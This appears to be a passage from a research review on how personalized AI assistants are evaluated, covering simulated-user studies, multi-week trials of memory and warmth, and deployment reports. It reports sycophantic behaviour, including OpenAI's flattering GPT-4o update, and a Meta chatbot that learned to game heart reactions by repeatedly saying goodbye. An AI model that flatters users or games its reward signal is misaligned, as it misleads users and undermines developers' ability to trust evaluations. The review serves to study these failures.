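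To compare simulated users with real ones, they picked 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They measured calibration error as the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users across the six levels. For example, on tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans, a gap of 21 points.

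| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
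| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated success rate was designed to average 50% over the six levels. This almost exactly matched the overall rate for real speakers of Standard American English but was about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference in success between the two dialects was statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55, at 19 points, although one of the two dialect groups in that age range had only 22 people.

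The differences between countries are less certain, because the success rates did not differ significantly and calibration error never averages out to zero in a small sample. About 40 people per group did four tasks each, which gives around 27 attempts per difficulty level, so chance alone would produce gaps of several points.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks, which the agent always failed with simulated users but completed 31% of the time with American users. Part of this gap is a selection effect. Bad luck probably contributed when the agent failed a task in all five simulated runs, so we would expect a higher success rate in any new test, even with the same simulator.

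### Better profiles, and the level of averaging

The most encouraging results come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. People used the assistants to get help with a maths problem or to write a document, then rated them from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same nine assistants, and an LLM judge rated the resulting conversations.

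With a basic prompt, the simulated maths students wrote about 88 words per message, while real ones wrote 16. Dou and colleagues therefore added profiles describing how each person wrote and interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification or gave brief answers. The profiles cut the average message to 24 words. With them, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for a simulator that had no profile but reasoned before replying. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones.

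Those correlations are for 27 group averages, such as one assistant's average rating on the hardest problems. The same simulators look quite different at other levels:

| Compared with human ratings | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 group averages | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Single conversations are hard to predict partly because people's experiences vary widely. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. Averaging about 16 conversations in each group removes much of this variation.

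The figure for ranking the nine assistants on documents is low for a different reason. People gave seven of them average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, which left little difference to rank them by. The other two, both small Phi-3 models, were clearly worse. The simulator also rated those two lower, so an ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, was 0.93.

GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulator then had to imitate, so the profiles could describe how the person behaved on that task. A developer testing a new assistant would have profiles only from earlier conversations, so the correlations might be lower.

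### When simulators agree and are all wrong

A developer might hope to catch such errors by running several simulators and trusting the results they agree on. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this idea on opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and the study compared their answers with those of real respondents.

All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they can agree on an estimate and all be wrong. But about two-thirds of the shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement among the models was therefore a better warning sign for differences between countries than for figures in a single country. When one estimate was wrong and another was acceptable, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 87% of the time for differences between countries and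 71% of the time for single-country figures.

Errors that raise two assistants' scores equally cancel out when the assistants are compared, which helps explain why simulators can rank assistants better than they can predict success rates or ratings. Suppose version A of the nurse's assistant would satisfy people 60% of the time and version B 50% of the time. If every simulator adds 20 points to both, the scores are 80 and 70, and A still ranks first. But if every simulator also adds 15 points for B's longer answers, they all rank B first, by 85 to 80.

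Zerhoudi's comparisons were still far from reliable. The average error was 16.6 percentage points for differences between countries, compared with 19.9 for single countries. Of the differences with enough data to judge, 64% were off by more than ten points. Answering a survey also differs from reacting to an assistant, so the share of error common to both sides of a comparison could be quite different in a chat.

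### Users who know too much

Newer models still have trouble reacting as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), another November study, used 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compared the user's actual next message with one written by a simulator.

Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. The simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After endorsements, it pushed back 16% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 58% of the time when that model judged it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time in the same two cases.

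In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator playing that user explained why it was wrong.

This matters for tests of sycophancy, in which a simulated user pressures an assistant to see whether it gives in. If the user objects mostly when the assistant is wrong, the test rarely checks whether the assistant would keep a correct answer under pressure. An assistant that always gave in could then appear to be sensibly accepting corrections.

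Other simulators came closer to people in this respect. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements, so it distinguished between them but objected far too often. The size of Luna's error is uncertain. After a challenge, it often wrote something like "I meant ...", which Huang's main analysis does not count as pushing back. About half of these messages were really disagreements, and counting them would reduce the gap between Luna and real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Language models did all the labelling, and nobody assigned the challenges at random.

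### Comparing systems and fitting individuals

The evidence supports using simulated users to rank systems roughly. Tests with simulated users identified the two weak writing assistants in *SimulatorArena* and separated the tuned models from the others in *PRISM-X*, at a small fraction of the cost of testing on people. Such a test could probably also show the nurse's developer that an assistant that forgets injuries is worse than one that remembers them.

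Simulated users are much less reliable for close comparisons, which include some of the most important ones for personalization. In *PRISM-X*, whether individual tuning adds anything to pooled tuning was a close call even among 530 people. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the individually tuned model first, as people did, but the twins that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model first. A researcher using only the second test would have concluded that individual tuning was slightly harmful.

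The kinds of simulated users tested so far also cannot stand in for a particular person. A developer can use one to discard poor versions of the assistant, but still needs evidence from the nurse to decide whether to give them the brief plan or the detailed one.

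## Trials of personalized chatbots over days and weeks

The real people in *PRISM-X* judged each chatbot after a few minutes. Someone who talks to an assistant every day might tire of it, come to rely on it or start treating other people differently, and researchers can see these changes only by following the same people over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), one of the first such trials to focus on personalization, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days.

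### Cohen's d

These trials measure outcomes on many scales, so researchers often convert the results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). If one group rates a chatbot 5.3 on average, another rates it 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.2.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and 71% of the time when d is 0.8.

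### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind first gave participants a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events, then randomly assigned them to three groups. In the survey group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's questionnaire. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations in the study. In the control group, it received neither. Each day had a new topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation, and each session lasted 15–20 minutes.

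People in both personalized groups noticed the personalization. When asked afterwards how well the chatbot knew them and tailored its answers, they gave clearly higher ratings than the control group. But they did not feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent than the control group did. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, and personalization did not make them rise faster.

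Akbulut and colleagues preregistered some of their analyses (published the plan before collecting the data) and corrected those results for the number of tests. The other analyses are exploratory and uncorrected. The table gives the main effects as Cohen's d, with statistically significant ones in bold.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Type of analysis | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
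| Closeness to the chatbot, five-day average | Preregistered | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Overall disclosure, as reported by the user | Preregistered | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Preregistered | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Preregistered | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | Preregistered | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Noticing the personalization | Exploratory | **0.67** | **0.79** |
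| Competence, first session | Exploratory | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Creepiness | Exploratory | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Advice uptake, first session | Exploratory | **−0.35** | **−0.41** |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Exploratory | **−0.23** | **−0.16** |

Nobody scored these chatbots on a benchmark, but one that tests whether an assistant uses information about its user would presumably have ranked both personalized versions above the control. That ranking would have correctly reflected that their answers were more personal, but it would have been a poor predictor of how close people felt to the chatbot or how competent they thought it was.

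### Advice, disclosure and other people

After the first session, both personalized groups were less ready than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone before any rapport has developed may feel presumptuous. That could explain the result in the survey group, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. It differed from the control chatbot only in being instructed to personalize its answers and avoid generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the gap.

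The two gaps were similar, at 0.34 points for memory and 0.39 for survey, so most of the survey group's reluctance may also have come from the instructions. The survey group's gap had shrunk by about half by the fifth day. The values of d in the table are also larger than most other trials would report for the same gaps, because for daily ratings Akbulut and colleagues divide by the variation that remains after their model accounts for lasting differences between people. Judging by the standard errors, d would be about 0.25 for both gaps if calculated the usual way.

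People in all three groups said their conversations became deeper and more intimate, with no difference between groups. The chat logs suggest a small difference that people may not have noticed. Personal disclosures increased faster in the memory group, although its five-day average (3.34, against 3.04 in the control group) was just short of being significantly higher. The counts don't measure whether the extra disclosures were sensitive, and people who tell an assistant more may also get better advice.

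One preregistered outcome did differ. Before and after the study, people rated how comfortable they were asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but held up better in the survey group, and the difference was significant for experts (d = 0.29). That figure is relative to comfort with chatbots, which was slightly lower in the survey group, so the direct difference in comfort with experts is probably nearer 0.2. Akbulut and colleagues also changed the planned analysis, replacing separate models for each kind of adviser with a combined one. They explain the difference between groups by suggesting that a chatbot that draws on a bank of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but the trial didn't test this.

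The fall in comfort with human advisers is harder to interpret because every group talked to a chatbot. Five days of thinking about boundaries and old grievances might have reduced that comfort even without a chatbot.

At the end, participants also judged a chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, believing that their bonus partly depended on submitting plausible ones. Personalization didn't lead them to accept more impossible suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, the memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but this isn't a sign of overreliance because those suggestions were worth accepting.

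The paper's main text includes more than thirty exploratory comparisons with the control group, not counting the check of whether people had noticed the personalization. Eight were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. So some of the eight are probably real effects, but we can't tell which.

### What a null result rules out

A null result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a modest one. Before the trial, Akbulut and colleagues chose a d of 0.30 as the smallest effect they cared about. They planned for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size, but analysed about 330.

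With groups of that size, the margin of error on an ordinary comparison is a d of about 0.15 either way. Closeness was 0.06 points higher in the survey group than in the control group (95% confidence interval roughly −0.20 to 0.32). A d of 0.30 would have been about half a point, so the trial is good evidence against a difference that large. It provides little evidence about a d of 0.10, which a trial of this size would fail to detect about three times in four, and more often after correcting for multiple tests.

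The nurse would hardly notice an effect of 0.10, but it might matter a great deal to a company making a decision that affects hundreds of millions of users. A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.30 would miss nearly all effects as small as those Cunningham and colleagues reported for changes to social media feeds.

The null results also apply only to the effect of adding information from outside the conversation, since the control chatbot could still respond to everything a person said during a 20-minute conversation. On these topics, that information may have added little. A chatbot doesn't need a stored fact about a nurse's dumbbells to discuss her ideal friendship, but a training plan that ignores her knee could injure her. The trial is therefore weak evidence against personalization for tasks that depend on facts the user won't think to repeat.

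### A month with a chatbot that remembers

A longer trial reached similar conclusions about memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for a random half of the participants and started afresh each time for the rest.

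People clearly noticed whether the chatbot had memory, rating how well it remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it, or on their emotional and social health after a month. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3 points out of 100), and it made AI in general seem a little more conscious (by 4.5 points).

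The trial's main purpose was to study chatbots that try to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of numbers that made the open model Llama 3.1 warmer when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. They used five strengths, from very cold to very warm, and also assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or politics.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. A developer who relied on first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much users would later prefer a warm assistant. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

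Attachment did not fade in the same way. People were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations with a warm version ended, and this difference grew over the month. Their interest in seeking AI companionship in future also rose by about 6 points. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

The warm versions had no significant effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These null results are more informative than those of Akbulut and colleagues because the narrow intervals leave little room for even a small average effect within a month. The memory comparison involved about 1,000 people per group, so its intervals should be similarly narrow.

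At first, people who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot liked it about 4 points more than those who discussed politics. After a month, however, discussing emotional matters had left them with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### A possible benefit for stress

The best hint that personalization might improve welfare comes from a much smaller, non-randomized study. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recruited 60 adults from a university community to discuss their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. In both groups of 30, the chatbot received a summary of earlier conversations and suggested exercises from the same list, such as paced breathing. One group also wore a ring that recorded sleep, heart rate and activity, and the chatbot received a description of how these differed from the wearer's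 own average.

Participants completed a standard questionnaire that scores perceived stress from 0 to 40:

| Average stress score | Start | After 4 sessions | After 8 sessions | After 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring data and past conversations | 23.9 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Past conversations only | 22.4 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Stress fell by about 2.3 points more in the ring group than in the other group over the 12 sessions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less, so the difference just missed statistical significance. The fall within the ring group was significant and the fall within the other group was not, but that doesn't establish that the two groups differed.

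Some of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall when people take a test again. The ring group began 1.5 points higher. If that gap was pure chance, we would expect it to disappear even without the chatbot, leaving a benefit of about 1.1 points. The study was likely to detect only large effects, with a d of around 0.74. Reliably detecting a d of 0.25, the final difference between the groups, would take about 250 people per group.

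The groups also responded to separate flyers, one of which advertised the ring, and only one group wore it. If the benefit is real, it might come from wearing a ring and paying attention to one's sleep rather than from how the chatbot uses the data.

Participants' reactions were much like those in the larger trials. In the ring group, 44% praised the chatbot for tailoring its responses, compared with 14% in the other group, but both groups rated its recommendations about equally. Nearly half the ring group reported problems with the sensor or tracking. One participant complained that the chatbot called a night's sleep bad when both they and the ring had rated it well.

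The study doesn't show that this kind of personalization reduces stress, but it makes a larger randomized trial worthwhile. It also tested personalization based on facts that people may not know about themselves, which could be more useful to a chatbot than a summary of what they said yesterday.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Trials of sycophancy showed the clearest gap between what people liked and what happened to them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people, each of whom encountered AI advice once. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

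People who got the endorsement felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 0.5 points higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who tested both versions on these people and chose by their ratings alone would have picked the sycophantic one.

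Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read "neutral" answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproval rather than the flattery. They also measured what people intended to do and did not follow up to see who apologized. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, however, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

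In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, so it was probably less flattering than most commercial assistants.

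People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better understood than those who used the neutral one, and found their chatbot more helpful. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their social contact with real people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). Their preference for getting personal advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker (d = 0.19). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their mood was no worse.

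These are small effects, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say it gave the most useful advice.

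Neither team varied personalization, and the chatbots in the three-week trial kept no memory of earlier conversations. The results matter for personalization mainly because developers train on users' ratings, and people in *PRISM-X* rewarded sycophancy along with more useful qualities. An assistant with a memory would also know more about the user that it could use for flattery. Testing whether memory strengthens these effects would require a trial that varies both memory and sycophancy.

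### Volunteers, topics and time

All of these studies paid people to take part, and the longer ones paid them to keep coming back, so few dropped out. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 90% of those who started finished all five sessions. But the averages may not reflect how people would use the chatbots outside a study, where some would abandon an intrusive one on the second day and others would talk to a warm one for three hours a night instead of stopping after ten minutes.

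Most outcomes are also self-reported. Chat logs differed from participants' own accounts of how much they disclosed, which suggests that self-reports can miss changes in behaviour. Participants usually chose from a list of topics or were assigned one, so the trials provide little evidence about the requests people choose to bring to an assistant with a long memory.

The personalized chatbots in these trials all worked by adding text to the model's prompt. None were trained further on the individual user, the method people liked best in *PRISM-X*, and none could search years of emails or conversations. The longest trial lasted four weeks, whereas the nurse in the running example has used her assistant for a year. After that long, it might have much more useful information about her, or its plans might still allow for a knee problem that healed in the spring.

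## Reports from deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants can observe the same users for years without paying them to use the product, but they publish little of what they see. The fullest public account of a release decision exists because the decision went wrong.

### An update that passed both tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

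OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gave the model newer data, and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

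Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 85%, one new signal 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
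| Main signal 70%, two new signals 15% each | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A developer who tested either new signal alone would see the candid answer win comfortably. With both, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI saw cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers, and how much they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update.

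Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested on users only the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it prolonged conversations and praised users excessively.

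The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was only a month older. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates, including GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was also better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

### Why the live test did not catch it

The offline evaluations missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. The A/B test measured reactions that flattery tends to improve. These included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well.

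The test may have correctly predicted that people would like HH. The users who complained loudest were not a random sample, and the average user might have kept enjoying the flattery for months. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to repair a relationship. HH might therefore have passed a longer A/B test with the same measures too.

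An average can also hide rare harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of these cases, and a count of known cases doesn't show how often ChatGPT causes such crises. After a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that share by half, an A/B test would need about 112,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT had enough users for such a test, at 500 million a week, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

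OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

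The new sycophancy test's next published results closely matched those from deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy offline, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Both sets of figures measure the model's answers, not their effects on users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so any flaw in that score could have affected both the model and its evaluation.

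Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that compared the two versions only by return visits might have concluded that reducing sycophancy was a mistake.

### Predicting hearts at Meta

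Offline scores can predict live reactions to a chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users give to about one reply in a thousand. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the estimates for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta measured in A/B tests. As at Amazon and Spotify, the offline scores estimated the same action that the live tests measured.

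None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two versions with a reward for predicted hearts, weighted differently in each, and compared them with a version trained without that reward. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
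| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The offline score correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the chatbot had partly learned to get them by saying goodbye. People often give a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and scored lower on safety.

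The gains are small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about one extra heart per 3,600 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with user retention. New users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who like the chatbot immediately would probably both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes users stay. Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy and don't claim to optimize satisfaction itself. They also advise against using the score without separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy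 and safety.

### A suspiciously good score

Another Meta team found that an unusually high offline score could be a bad sign. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the product's public launch in July 2024 and tested each in a seven-day A/B test. Seven increased both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much active users used them).

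The twelfth version was the exception. In offline tests, Meta compared each version's replies with the previous version's, using a preference model trained on annotators' choices. For successful versions, this model typically favoured the new replies 50–65% of the time on user prompts. It favoured the twelfth version's replies 70.7% of the time, but in the A/B test depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

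Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model overrated. The win rate on internal traffic, only 43.7%, was a warning. Meta now treats win rates above 65% as a danger sign. One failure is weak evidence for that exact threshold, but the later versions that stayed below it did better.

An offline evaluator can also go out of date. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 56–58% of those from the next three batches, compared with 50% for guessing.

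### The same questions in 800 accounts

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested how much a chatbot's answers vary from user to user. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own account, starting a new chat each time, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. The other four came from two standard benchmarks, MMLU (academic knowledge) and ETHICS (moral judgment). For comparison, the researchers repeatedly ran the same prompts on the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, which supplies no user history.

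On all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more in users' own accounts than in runs without history. Asked which companies the user might like, the model suggested Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% without history, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. On one MMLU question, the model gave all four possible answers across users' accounts, including some it never gave without history.

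Wang, Ho and Koyejo had picked four benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the questions were not typical. To estimate the effect on a whole benchmark, they gave the models invented profiles or other people's chat histories and asked 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between ten simulated users than between ten ordinary runs, and Gemini's scores with simulated users were consistently lower than in any of its ordinary runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

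The simulation didn't test whether histories affect different models differently, so it doesn't fully support Wang, Ho and Koyejo's conclusion that personalization could completely reorder such a leaderboard. If the nurse's history lowered every model's score by three points, for example, the order would stay the same.

The comparison with real accounts also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because a chat product can differ from the API in other ways, such as its system prompt. The researchers told ChatGPT users to switch memory on, which may have made personalization stronger than usual. About half of the people who started the survey dropped out, and 4 of the 32 chats that the researchers could check contained earlier messages, contrary to the instructions.

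Personalization is supposed to produce more varied recommendations, and the study didn't measure whether they suited anyone. Varied answers to a medical question are harder to defend, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. A published score of 80% on medical questions was obtained without user history, so the nurse can't use it to determine how accurate the assistant will be in her account. Its accuracy there could be higher or lower, and the company would have to test the model with realistic histories to find out.

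### Better recall, same satisfaction

The most direct test of a memory benchmark in daily use is a university study, *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026). Forty people wrote for four months to Luke, an AI diary companion that ran on GPT-4.1-mini and always received a summary of earlier conversations. Each of the 1,872 sessions was randomly assigned either the summary alone or one of six larger memories, the largest of which put every earlier message in the prompt. Users rated each session from 1 to 7.

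On existing benchmarks, which ask direct questions about past conversations, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the largest memory. But among the 29 users whose ratings passed the quality checks, satisfaction was 0.06 standard deviations lower in sessions with the largest memory than in those with the summary alone. With about 180 sessions per condition, the margin of error is roughly 0.2, so a benefit much above 0.15 is unlikely.

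Sumida and colleagues suggest that answering a question about the past differs from using the past in conversation. In one session, a user planned to relax with music that Luke, the assistant, had recommended. Luke replied that it hoped the music would bring some calm, but didn't mention any of the artists. When asked directly, the same model with the same memory named Bruno Mars and four Japanese artists.

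They collected 72 moments like this, in which a user had referred to something from an earlier session or tested Luke's memory. With the largest memory, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts correctly, the highest share of any condition. But only 22.2% of its natural replies showed that it remembered the topic, the lowest share of any condition. The replies mentioned 7.9% of the individual facts, though that figure overstates the failure, because a good reply about relaxing music needn't list five musicians.

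In sessions with such moments, users were 0.56 standard deviations more satisfied when the reply showed that Luke remembered. This result is only just statistically significant, comes from 48 sessions, and may partly reflect other differences between the sessions. Accuracy on direct questions made no difference to satisfaction.

A simpler explanation for the flat ratings is that memory rarely came up. Sumida and colleagues found an explicit reference to it in only about 3.5% of sessions. If handling those references well raised satisfaction by 0.56 in those sessions and had no effect in others, the overall average would rise by about 0.02, far too little for this trial to detect. By contrast, most of the benchmarks they compare have one question about memory for every four to seven user messages.

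The trial can't show the value of a reliably good memory, because users moved between good and bad memories from session to session. All versions had the summary, so the result doesn't mean that an assistant with no memory would do as well. A diary companion may also need less recall than the nurse's training plan, where one missed fact could injure her.

### Personalization that users do not notice

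Satisfaction ratings can also miss effects that users can't see. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) asked 20 people at an American university to spend up to an hour building a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said ChatGPT had personalized the result, and for eight of them it had filled whole sections with what it knew about them. One participant, who had previously used ChatGPT to edit her CV, didn't have to change the professional skills it listed. Others complained of irrelevant details from old conversations, or of text that didn't sound like them.

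All 13 described personalized content, and nobody mentioned the layout, colours or code. Yet in a separate experiment with 800 generated websites, Entezami and Endres found that all of these could change when the prompt gave a different name and age. For example, GPT-4.1 gave older women green pages and older men dark blue ones, and wrote about 23% less styling code for older people. That experiment used new chats without memory, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT's memory affected the 20 participants' websites. Six of the 20 had no saved memories, and no one built the same site with memory off.

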